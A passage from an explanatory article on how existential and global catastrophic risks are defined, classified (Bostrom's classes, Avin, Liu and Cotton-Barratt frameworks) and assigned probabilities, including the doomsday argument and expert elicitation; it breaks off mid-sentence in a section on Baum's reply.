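# How existential risks are classified and estimated: frameworks, probability methods and the anthropic shadow

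## What existential risk is and why it is hard to study

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term around the turn of the century. Existential risk studies, the field that grew up around it, covers what could cause such a catastrophe, how probable it is and where people could intervene. Nobody has ever observed one, so much of the debate in the field is about its methods.

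Much of the research came out of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The Cambridge centre's first conference supplied many of the papers in a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures*. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) reprinted several of those papers alongside later work. Researchers in the field disagree about how to classify the risks, how to estimate their probabilities, and whether humanity's own survival distorts the evidence from the past.

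### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose worst outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under the second half of this definition, a disaster that leaves millions alive still qualifies if their descendants can never rebuild.

Global catastrophic risk is a wider category than existential risk. It covers any risk of death or damage on a global scale, whether or not humanity would recover, while existential risk covers only catastrophes from which humanity would not recover. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain this distinction in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be a global catastrophe, but Bostrom expected humanity to recover from it eventually. He counted all-out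 nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody can rule out that it would kill everyone or leave survivors who never regain an industrial civilisation.

The threshold for a global catastrophe is less settled. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, review several: ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses; the deaths of a tenth of the world's population; and the deaths of a quarter of it together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The choice affects which events count as global catastrophes. On the highest estimate they cite, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 100 million people, about 5.4% of humanity, which meets the first threshold but not the other two.

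American law defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom did. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which excludes a permanent collapse with survivors. People who use different definitions of "existential risk" are therefore estimating different things.

### Why ordinary risk analysis struggles

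An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires among similar houses, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Part of Bostrom's point was that societies adapted their institutions to epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by suffering them repeatedly, while an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt. Some risks have partial precedents. Small meteor impacts help astronomers estimate the frequency of large ones, and the human population may have fallen to between three and ten thousand people around 70,000 years ago, though researchers dispute the date, the size of the fall and the part a volcanic eruption played in it. Most of the technological risks on Bostrom's list lack even partial precedents.

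The causes also interact. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that a global catastrophe tends to involve a precipitating event, a breakdown of systems that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to take adequate steps against it. An estimate of the catastrophe's probability therefore has to account for all three, not just the event. Analysts cannot safely multiply the three probabilities as if they were independent, because one part may make another more likely. For example, a war that ruins harvests may also close the ports through which food aid would travel.

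Existential risk is also hard to study because assessing a risk can change it. If a frightening estimate persuades governments to act, the risk falls and the estimate is no longer accurate. Beard and colleagues note that this happens in many fields of risk analysis. Their working assumption is that people will keep mitigating a risk about as much as they did when it was assessed. They suspect that this overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and policy, but they allow that it could understate the risk if economic development makes global systems more fragile.

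### Lists of hazards, and Bostrom's four classes

Early researchers mostly dealt with these difficulties by studying one danger at a time. They picked an event that could plausibly kill a large part of humanity and traced the steps from that event to the deaths. For example, nuclear war would burn cities, the fires would put soot into the stratosphere, and the soot would cause famine. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) describes most previous research this way. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* still takes one danger at a time, covering artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and gives the likelihood and consequences of each where feasible.

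Studying each risk separately has considerable advantages. Specialists work on the risks they understand, and each risk may have its own remedy, such as deflecting an asteroid. Avin and colleagues call this research fruitful, but they argue that a single discipline studying a single scenario will miss the interactions between threats and the systems people depend on.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) argue in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that the lists miss slow, complicated routes to humanity's end if they include only dangers that lead there directly and fairly soon. A government that blocks every listed path may therefore lower the total risk by less than it thinks. How much less is hard to say, since nobody has measured the unlisted paths either. The newer frameworks sort risks by the systems they affect, the weaknesses they exploit or the defences they must pass, and all start from some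 version of this objection.

Bostrom's paper contains such a list but also sorts the entries into four classes. Three of the classes refer to "posthumanity", his word for a future society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater capacities and much longer lives.

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, through accident or a deliberate act. An engineered virus could be the cause.
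- Crunches: human life goes on, but humanity never develops into posthumanity. Survivors of a collapse might find that their ancestors had already used up the easily mined coal and oil.
- Shrieks: humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. A repressive world government might settle permanently on a few mistaken values.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually, irrevocably loses the things we value, for example because competition favours colonists who spend everything they have on further colonisation.

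The scheme sorts risks by their end state, so the same cause can fall into more than one class. Nuclear war is a bang if everyone dies and a crunch if some survive without ever recovering, and Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people, with the wrong goals) under both bangs and shrieks. A single class can also contain very different causes. Bangs include both an asteroid impact and a terrorist's virus, though hardly any measure would address both causes. Knowing a risk's class is therefore little help in deciding what to prevent and how.

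The classes also rest on a judgement about what a good future would be. Bostrom conceded this for shrieks, whose definition includes the word "desirable". He noted that if a desirable future has to include most of the people now alive, then even a smooth passage to posthumanity eighty years from now would count as an existential disaster, unless medicine or cryonics had preserved those people until then. He left that problem open. Readers who do not measure humanity's potential by posthumanity will also have trouble with the definition of crunches.

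### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Researchers who study ordinary disasters have long treated the triggering event as only one part of the risk. *Understanding disaster risk*, on the United Nations' PreventionWeb site, defines the parts. A hazard is the process or event that may cause harm. Exposure is the people, buildings and other assets that lie where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is whatever makes those people and assets more susceptible to harm from the hazard. A violent earthquake under an empty desert is a hazard but hardly a disaster, because almost nothing is exposed to it.

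Two earthquakes six weeks apart in early 2010 show how much the parts of a risk can differ. Florida International University's *The 2010 Haitian earthquake aftermath* compares them. The January earthquake in Haiti had a magnitude of 7.0 and killed an estimated 222,570 people. The February earthquake in Chile had a magnitude of 8.8, was at least 500 times more powerful, and killed 562. Exposure, counted as residents of the main area of impact, was also greater in Chile, at 13.7 million people compared with 4.5 million in southwestern Haiti. On those figures, about one resident in 20 died in Haiti and about one in 24,000 in Chile.

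The comparison needs some care because magnitude describes an earthquake at its source, not the shaking at a particular place. The Haitian earthquake was shallower and began 25 kilometres from the capital, and some towns close to it shook harder than any of the Chilean towns in the comparison. But Port-au-Prince and the Chilean city of Concepción shook with the same intensity, VIII or "severe" on the Mercalli scale. The buildings were very different. Haiti had almost no building standards that accounted for earthquakes. Chile's codes were comparable to California's, according to an engineer in Scientific American's *Why Chile fared better than Haiti*. Vulnerability probably explains most of the gap in deaths, and Haiti could have reduced its vulnerability even though it could do nothing about the fault.

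A list of existential hazards covers only the first of these parts. This hardly matters for some hazards, such as a physics experiment that altered the laws of nature, because preparation would save no one. But in a pandemic or a volcanic winter, the state of hospitals, food stores and governments could determine whether the catastrophe becomes existential.

### Two notions of probability

An analyst has to decide what a probability is before estimating an existential risk. On the frequentist view, it is the long-run frequency of an event over many trials or a long record. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least one kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or roughly a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. This is the frequency of impacts rather than extinctions, since an extinction would probably take a larger body.

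On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, so it can apply to an event that has never happened and could happen only once. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom calls it an existential risk at the time because people had some reason to think it possible and had to decide based on what they knew. Such probabilities are subjective but not arbitrary. Beard and colleagues stress that anyone who states one must give reasons, which others can then challenge. Existential risk researchers mostly treat probabilities as degrees of belief, while treating them as frequencies is more common in public health.

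Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a degree of belief in the light of evidence. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

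where P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) the likelihood and P(H | E) the posterior.

Take an invented case. Some kind of plague would kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to record it. Either such plagues are frequent, with a 10% chance in each century, or they are rare, with a 1% chance. An analyst thinks the two equally probable, so the prior for "frequent" is 0.5. The evidence is a reliable record of ten centuries with no such plague. If plagues are frequent, the likelihood of that record is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. If they are rare, it is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.90. The posterior for "frequent" is then

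(0.35 × 0.5) / (0.35 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.28

A second analyst accepts the same record and likelihoods but starts out 90% confident that plagues are frequent. The table shows the probability each analyst gets from the theorem after ten quiet centuries, and what each would get after a hundred.

| Prior for "frequent" | Posterior after 10 quiet centuries | Posterior after 100 quiet centuries |
|---|---|---|
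| 50% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 78% | under 0.1% |

Suppose two analysts start with different estimates, or priors, of the chance of a plague in the next century. After ten centuries of the same evidence, one could put the chance at about 3.5% and the other at about 8%, without either making a mistake. After a hundred centuries, they would agree on about 1%. In most sciences, evidence keeps arriving and the starting point soon stops mattering, but evidence about existential risk is sparse, and Beard and colleagues conclude that priors carry disproportionate weight in this field.

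The calculation also relies on there being survivors. If the plague were one that kills everybody, anyone able to consult the record would find no such plagues in it, whether they were frequent or rare. Researchers disagree about which likelihoods belong in the formula in that case.

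## Three ways to classify the risks: affected systems, vulnerabilities and layers of defence

Avin and colleagues proposed the framework based on affected systems, and Liu and colleagues proposed the one based on vulnerabilities. Both papers first came out in 2018. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg proposed the framework based on layers of defence in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020).

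### Critical systems and how damage spreads

Avin and colleagues divide a global catastrophe into three components: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate it. In a large asteroid impact, for example, the critical system is the food supply, which fails because dust blocks the sunlight that crops need. The damage spreads because the atmosphere carries the dust around the world, and prevention fails because nobody has the technology to deflect the asteroid.

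A system is critical if disturbing it beyond some limit would seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count 45 such systems in the classification by Avin and colleagues, which arranges them in a hierarchy. Physical systems and the cycles that move carbon and water around the planet are near the bottom. Cells, organs, organisms and ecosystems are above them, and "sociotechnological" systems such as food supply, health care and utilities are at the top. People depend less directly on a power grid than on their own organs, but the systems at the top sustain a population of the present size and help it recover from shocks.

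Most failures of a critical system stay local. A regional crop failure becomes a global catastrophe only if something spreads the damage. This could be a global natural process, such as wind; a human network, such as air travel or the internet; or a replicator (anything that copies itself), such as a virus or a computer worm. A modern pandemic combines a replicator with a human network, because infected passengers carry the virus through airports.

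Prevention and mitigation can fail because of individuals, relations between people, institutions, or gaps in cooperation between institutions. Avin and colleagues give the example of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry also had to promote it, so they had poor incentives to enforce safety.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the scheme by placing eight scenarios in a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms: asteroid impact, volcanic supereruption, natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, a bioengineered pathogen, weaponised AI, and the rapid warming that would follow if a programme to cool the planet suddenly stopped. Each cell lists the scenarios that could bring down a given system through a given mechanism. The main result is that asteroid impacts, supereruptions and nuclear wars could all block sunlight and cause mass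 starvation. Producing food without sunlight would help in all three cases, whereas deflecting an asteroid helps in only one. Avin and colleagues conclude that alternative foods may deserve more attention.

This finding was not entirely new, as Avin and colleagues cite a 2015 book by Denkenberger and Pearce on feeding everyone through such a disaster. They also caution that a measure that works against several risks is not necessarily a priority, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk matter too.

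They chose familiar scenarios and do not claim to cover every risk. They also admit that some of their critical systems overlap, as ocean acidity does with the carbon cycle. They say that filling in the scheme properly would take experts from many fields and regular updates, and that even a search of every combination could miss something.

Avin and colleagues also left prevention and mitigation failures out of the grid, because including them would have split every scenario into many smaller ones. For example, "natural pandemic" is a single entry, but a government would need different policies to stop a pandemic that begins with poor veterinary surveillance and one that begins with an accidental release from a laboratory. The grid therefore arguably omits the information a government could use most directly.

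### Slow and "boring" paths to ruin

Liu and colleagues argue that an event big enough to kill nearly everyone would be sufficient for an existential catastrophe but isn't necessary. A fairly minor shock could be enough if society were already fragile. They draw on studies of past civilisations, some of which declined slowly through several interacting causes, while others looked stable until a small disturbance caused their collapse. They call the modern equivalents "boring apocalypses", in which no single step need look dangerous enough to be listed as a risk.

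The historical evidence is limited because past collapses were regional and left many people alive elsewhere. Liu and colleagues respond that formerly separate civilisations have now merged, so causes that once ruined one society could ruin all of them. This is plausible, but they do not estimate how likely it is.

They write existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure as a reminder that all three matter, while noting that this is not a mathematically valid equation. They then sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arose. Their passive, active and intended vulnerabilities correspond to the legal concepts of omission, negligence and intention.

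| How it came about | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| It comes with being human and living on Earth | Ontological: people need a steady supply of food, water, air and light | Ontological: people share a planet with supervolcanoes |
| People failed to act, or caused it indirectly | Passive: governments have not invested in foods that would see people through a volcanic winter | Indirect: fishing fleets catch more than the oceans can replace |
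| People acted carelessly, or caused it directly while pursuing something else | Active: centralised, similar power grids could fail in a solar flare | Direct: farmers and developers clear forests |
| People want it for a purpose | Intended: nuclear forces stand ready to launch on a warning that may be false | Intentional: states keep nuclear weapons for deterrence |

Liu and colleagues divide the passive and active vulnerabilities further into built, institutional and cultural ones. Distrust of the authorities, for example, is a cultural vulnerability that can undermine the response to a disaster. They divide indirect and direct exposures by whether society or nature is exposed.

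These categories are hard to apply. It is not obvious why overfishing is an indirect exposure and deforestation a direct one, and Liu and colleagues concede that the line between active and passive is thin for institutions. Vulnerability and exposure are also hard to separate at a global scale. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that air travel could count as a vulnerability but also turns a local exposure to a disease into a global one. For this reason, they treat exposure as part of vulnerability.

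The types are more useful for deciding what law can do. Law and policy can do little about ontological vulnerabilities, such as the need for food. They can do more about passive and active ones, and most about those that people maintain on purpose. Liu and colleagues want governments to start reducing these vulnerabilities now, alongside technical work on hazards. They worry that a simple technical fix, such as more capacity to make vaccines, could give politicians an excuse to put off harder reforms.

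They think ordinary improvements in government might do more to protect humanity from catastrophe than anyone intended, though they acknowledge that new rules could create new risks or inherit the faults of existing institutions. They do not draft any particular law or treaty.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only human extinction, which is narrower than existential risk. To cause extinction, a risk has to get through three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe and recover. They assign each risk to one class per layer, based on how it gets through that layer.

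- Prevention: a natural risk, such as an asteroid, starts without human involvement. If a fairly small group starts the harm, the risk is unseen when they do not know of the danger, an accident when they know but do not intend it, and malicious when they intend it. If a very large number of people are involved, it is a latent risk when they do not know, a commons risk when they know but fail to coordinate, and a conflict risk when they mean to do harm.
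- Response: a large risk is already global before anyone can respond. A leverage risk grows enormously in a few steps, as when a handful of people can start a nuclear war. A cascading risk grows through many smaller steps, as an epidemic does.
- Resilience: a ubiquity risk reaches everywhere people could live, as a gamma-ray burst might. A vector risk travels with people, as a virus does. An agency risk involves someone deliberately trying to reach everyone. A habitat risk ruins the environment people need, and a capability risk removes an ability that humanity needs for long-term survival.

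An engineered virus released by terrorists would be a malicious risk, a cascading risk and a vector risk. These classes help identify policies that would work against many risks at once. For example, restricting access to dangerous information could stop many different malicious groups, whatever system each planned to attack. Early detection is especially valuable for cascading risks because the damage can be contained while it is still small.

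### Dividing a budget between the layers

The three layers also give a formula for the probability that a particular risk causes extinction within some period:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe leads to extinction. Because g and e are conditional on the earlier steps, the formula does not assume that the steps are independent.

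Suppose c is 0.5, g is 0.2 and e is 0.01. Then p is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Cutting c by 0.1 lowers p by 20%, to 0.0008. Cutting g by the same amount lowers p by 50%, to 0.0005, because 0.1 is half of g but only a fifth of c. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing relative changes. Halving any one of the three numbers halves p, so a funder does best to work on whichever it can halve most cheaply.

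The best layer to fund changes as money is spent, because the cheapest measures usually come first. Suppose the first $100 million spent on response would halve g, and a second $100 million would cut what remains of g by only a quarter. Suppose also that the first $100 million spent on resilience would cut e by a third. Someone with $100 million should spend it all on response, while someone with $200 million should split it equally between response and resilience. With a larger budget still, prevention will probably become worth funding. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three layers when the budget is large enough, and why their recommendation may not hold for a small budget.

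It also fails when one layer is close to useless. If a large asteroid strikes, the damage will almost certainly be global, so g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. Money is better spent on finding and deflecting asteroids, or on securing food for the survivors.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out interactions between the layers. Travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow its spread but also delay research on a treatment. If the restrictions cut g from 0.2 to 0.1 but raised e from 0.01 to 0.015, p would fall by 25% rather than 50%. Interactions can also help, since the same restrictions might hinder a malicious group. The formula is correct in both cases, but a funder who looks at one layer at a time will misjudge how much their money reduces the risk.

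Some conditions weaken several layers of defence without themselves threatening extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these underlying risk factors. A regional war, for example, could damage the international cooperation that prevention and response both need. They compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, the runway collision at Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes there, and the congestion prevented planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack removed a safeguard, though it did not directly cause the collision. They consider it an open question whether it is better to work on risk factors, classes of risk or individual risks, and it cannot be answered with the formula for a single risk.

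### A false alarm, classified three ways

Suppose a faulty warning system reports incoming missiles and a government launches its own. The resulting nuclear war sends soot into the stratosphere, harvests fail for years, and everyone eventually dies. The table applies each scheme to this scenario.

| Scheme | Classification | Remedies it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Avin and colleagues | Critical systems: sunlight, then food. Spread: soot in the atmosphere. Prevention failure: a faulty warning system and an institution that trusted it | Foods that need no sunlight |
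| Liu and colleagues | Intended vulnerability: readiness to launch on warning. Intentional exposure: arsenals for deterrence. Passive vulnerability: no investment in alternative foods | A different launch policy; a deterrent that could not cause a nuclear winter |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Accident, leverage, habitat | Fail-safe warning systems; checks on the few people who can order a launch; food reserves and shelters |

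Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give this classification themselves and contrast it with a conventional war that escalates to nuclear war and leaves survivors who never rebuild. They class that second case as conflict, leverage and capability. In Avin and colleagues' grid, both cases would fall under the single entry for nuclear war, because the grid does not record how the war began.

On Liu and colleagues' approach, the hazard is an almost trivial one, a faulty sensor, which can end civilisation only because governments chose to keep nuclear weapons ready. Liu and colleagues quote the economist Kenneth Boulding, who argued that nuclear weapons would not deter anybody if there were no chance of their going off. If Boulding was right, governments cannot remove this vulnerability completely without giving up deterrence, even if they improve their warning systems.

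### Starting from the hazard, the system or the society

Liu and colleagues call Avin and colleagues' scheme "elegant" but do not compare it with their own. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think their scheme complements that of Avin and colleagues. They say Avin and colleagues' long list of critical systems shows which disciplines are relevant, and the account of prevention failures addresses why governments do not carry out good policies. But they caution that a natural and an engineered pandemic could damage the same systems and spread in the same way, yet call for different policies. They also see their work as serving Liu and colleagues' aim of looking beyond hazards.

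Researchers still disagree about where to begin. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), makes the best case for beginning with hazards. It argues that analysts need to identify a hazard in order to find the vulnerabilities and exposures that go with it. This seems right for many systems. A power grid that survives floods may still fail in a solar storm, so asking whether it is vulnerable in general tells us little.

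Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts on which of the 302 hazards in a UN catalogue could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They used 254 responses, a literature review and two expert consultations to choose ten, including volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and nuclear winter. The catalogue did not seem to include hazards from AI, so they discussed AI separately, together with climate change. This supports Liu and colleagues' objection that people choosing from a list cannot pick hazards that are missing from it. Stauffer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by looking for traits that the ten hazards share, such as spreading by themselves and overwhelming established emergency services, which a government could prepare for without knowing which hazard will come next.

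Arnscheidt and colleagues start instead from the worldwide system of trade, technology and politics, which they argue produces most of the worrying hazards as well as the vulnerabilities. Companies profit from selling fossil fuels and states compete for better weapons, so treating the resulting hazards as external misses their causes. The system can also amplify a hazard, as when trade restrictions during a food shortage push prices up further. And it creates latent risk, which becomes active only under certain conditions. For example, the depletion of coal and oil in Bostrom's crunches would trap people only after a collapse.

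Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate growing vulnerability with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they fall, they all fall at once. Global trade may similarly smooth over small shortages while making a worldwide failure more likely. They acknowledge that talking about "the global system" can hide the fact that some companies and governments create much more of the risk than others.

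The schemes also differ in how much they value completeness. Avin and colleagues want broad coverage, partly because they hope to discover risks that nobody has considered. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose their categories by asking how each would affect policy, and accept a coarser classification. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that nobody can know the full state of such a complex system, which is a reason to doubt that any classification can be complete. Breadth is still useful, because even Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' class for unseen risks can only include a risk once somebody has thought of it.

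There is some evidence that Liu and colleagues' scheme has helped researchers find something that a list of hazards had missed, which is one test of such a scheme. Sundaram and Mani describe a 2021 study, led by Mani, that used the idea of existential vulnerabilities to look for places where volcanoes lie close to shipping lanes, submarine cables and other critical systems. The study suggested that an eruption much smaller than a supereruption could cause a global catastrophe by disrupting these systems. Avin and colleagues' scheme has also guided much of the research at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the anthology that reprinted it.

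The evidence that the schemes have influenced governments is much weaker. Sundaram and Mani report that risks are still mostly governed hazard by hazard, with separate arrangements for biological and nuclear weapons, for example, and much patchier ones for the vulnerabilities that hazards share. National risk assessments also tend to list hazards. According to *What could go wrong?*, a literature review on catastrophic risks, Switzerland's assessment covers AI, pandemics, supereruptions and several others, while Canada's and New Zealand's cover fewer. UNDRR's *Global Risk Dialogue* included an online session on what the 2023 report meant for governance, but there is no documented case of a government or agency changing a decision because of any of the three schemes.

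## How likely is a catastrophe? Ten methods of estimation and the dispute over them

To use Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula, a funder needs values for c, g and e, which none of the classification schemes provides. Beard and colleagues reviewed where such numbers come from. They collected 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards, from 66 sources and across 13 kinds of hazard, and rated ten estimation methods, including a few that nobody had yet applied to existential risk.

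They rated each method on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles and reports doubt), accessibility (whether a small research group could apply it) and utility (whether its results would help someone choose a policy). An asterisk marks the ratings they were less confident in.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
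| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Pooled opinion | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
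| Weighted pooling | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

These ratings are informal judgements, and they have changed. In *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, Rowe and Beard (2018) rated extrapolation high for rigour and individual opinion high for handling uncertainty. The 2020 review rated them low and very low respectively. The criteria had changed slightly, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

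### The doomsday argument

Some arguments about extinction use no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie developed. Its premise is that people alive today should not expect to occupy an unusual place in human history.

Gott's version uses humanity's total lifespan and assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. There is then a 2.5% chance that the present falls in the last fortieth, in which case the time left is at most a thirty-ninth of the time already past. If humanity is 200,000 years old, a thirty-ninth is about 5,100 years, so the chance of extinction within that time is about 2.5%.

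Leslie's version counts people and uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose 100 billion people have been born so far, and the eventual total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random person's chance of having any particular place in the order of births is 1 in 200 billion in the smaller population and 1 in 200 trillion in the larger. Our own place is thus a thousand times more likely if humanity ends early, and an analyst who started with a probability of 1% for the smaller total should raise it to about 91%.

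Critics reply that if there are a thousand times more people, any given person is also a thousand times more likely to exist, which brings the figure back to 1%. Philosophers still disagree about whether to count one's own existence as evidence in this way. Estimates based on the argument also differ, with one version giving a 20% chance of extinction within a century, far more than Gott's. But Beard and colleagues think such arguments can help set a prior, since priors matter so much in this field.

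### Past frequencies, toy models and near misses

Analysts can estimate the annual probability of asteroid impacts and eruptions by counting past events. If an event has no precedent, they can use a toy model (a deliberately simple mathematical model) to relate it to events that have happened. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, for example, assumed that deaths from biological attacks follow a power law, under which larger events become rarer at a steady rate. They used this assumption to estimate the chance of an attack far deadlier than any on record.

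Other toy models multiply the probabilities of a chain of events. Lipsitch and Inglesby used one to estimate the risk that research on enhanced influenza viruses would cause a pandemic, as did Fouchier. The model combines the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected with the chance that biosecurity then fails. Beard and colleagues report that the two results differ by a factor of more than ten million. Fouchier objected that old accident records do not reflect modern safety standards. Rowe and Beard point out that even the choice between counting infections per laboratory and per worker affects the answer.

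Short records can also miss rare events. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, there is a 67% chance that a hundred-year record contains no hits. Gordon Woo, who studies disaster risk, therefore proposes that analysts also use near misses, such as asteroids that passed close by. But near misses are hard to define. Rowe and Beard ask whether an aeroplane has nearly hit a building if it passes one metre away, or two. Leaving near misses out makes the risk look too small, but including them requires a subjective decision about which ones count. The record may also lack any catastrophe that would have left nobody to record it, which is the objection behind the anthropic shadow.

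### Fault trees, Bayesian networks and large models

An analyst who builds a fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. The tree joins failures with an "and" gate if all of them must occur, or with an "or" gate if any one is enough. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler used this method for inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. With 90% confidence, they put the annual probability between 0.001% and 7%. If that probability stayed constant, the chance of war over a century would be 0.1% at the lower figure and more than 99.9% at the upper.

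Rowe and Beard argue that even such a wide range is useful to policymakers, because a risk whose upper bound is this high deserves more attention than risks that we know to be much lower.

Simple fault trees handle dependence between failures badly. Suppose two warning systems each fail with a probability of 1%. If they are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.01%. But if they share software, and the second fails half the time when the first does, that probability is 0.5%, fifty times higher. A Bayesian network deals with this by giving every event a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it. The analyst has to fill in every table, often with little evidence. When Beard and colleagues wrote their review, Li and colleagues had built such a network for catastrophic floods in China, but nobody had built one for existential risk.

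Researchers can also adapt an existing large scientific model. Xu and Ramanathan did this with climate models to estimate the probability of catastrophic warming. Beard and colleagues rate the approach highly on everything except accessibility, because only people who know a model well can safely alter it. Most such models were not built for catastrophes, so it can be unclear whether an extreme result reflects a real danger or a fault in the model.

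### Asking people

The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation odds "no better than fifty-fifty" of surviving the century. Readers can easily mistake the purpose of such a figure. According to Rowe and Beard, the economist Nicholas Stern produced a widely cited extinction estimate only to find the highest discount rate (the rate at which economists mark down future benefits) that might be justified, not to make a prediction.

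Pooling many people's estimates can cancel out individual errors if those errors are independent. They may not be in surveys at conferences, where people know each other and share assumptions. Multiplying pooled estimates can also give misleading results. Suppose three experts put the probability of superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the probability that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 50% and 90% respectively. Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but the experts' own overall estimates are 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

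A more demanding approach gives extra weight to people with good track records. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified "superforecasters", who predicted world events better than professional intelligence analysts. Their advantage shrank considerably for events more than a year away. Nobody can have a track record of predicting extinctions, and it is unclear how far skill at short-term questions carries over.

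Structured expert elicitation aims to improve the estimates themselves through training, discussion and revision. In the Delphi technique, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The IDEA protocol lets experts argue directly before they submit final estimates in private, without pressing them to agree. Careful questioning can also change experts' answers. When David Manheim interviewed infectious disease experts, many at first denied that a natural disease could ever kill a billion people. After he asked what fundamental reason ruled it out and what properties such a disease would need, only one still called it impossible, on the grounds that public health services would always stop it in time.

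Prediction markets reward accurate forecasters with money or points, but nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out. The forecasting site Metaculus therefore asks users to answer its extinction question in good faith. Their median estimate in February 2018 was a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Markets can also avoid the problem by taking bets on related events that people would survive, such as a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon.

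### What the published numbers rested on

Of the 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to data, models or analytical arguments. These included every source on AI, which many people in the field consider the greatest risk. Opinion may be all that is available in such cases, but Beard and colleagues were disappointed that so few of the people offering it used even simple safeguards. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, yet hardly any of these estimates came with evidence that the estimator had been trained.

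They also found that researchers kept citing weak estimates when better ones existed. One estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is popular in the field, although volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Several sources take a probability of extinction from an unpublished 2006 working paper that is no longer online. Beard and colleagues attribute much of the poor practice to experts' concern for their reputations, since admitting uncertainty may make them look less credible and explaining their reasoning gives critics something to attack.

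Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel compared several methods in 2013, using nine criteria that included transparency and the effort required. They did not find a single best method either. They proposed giving a panel of experts the results of every method and then asking for overall estimates. Beard and colleagues think this would cost too much and blur together quite different perspectives. They would rather researchers chose a method to suit their purpose, and recommend structured elicitation for AI in particular.

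### Baum's reply and the problem of severity

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, welcomed the review but argued that the probability of an existential catastrophe cannot be separated from severity. For a given event, such as a nuclear war,

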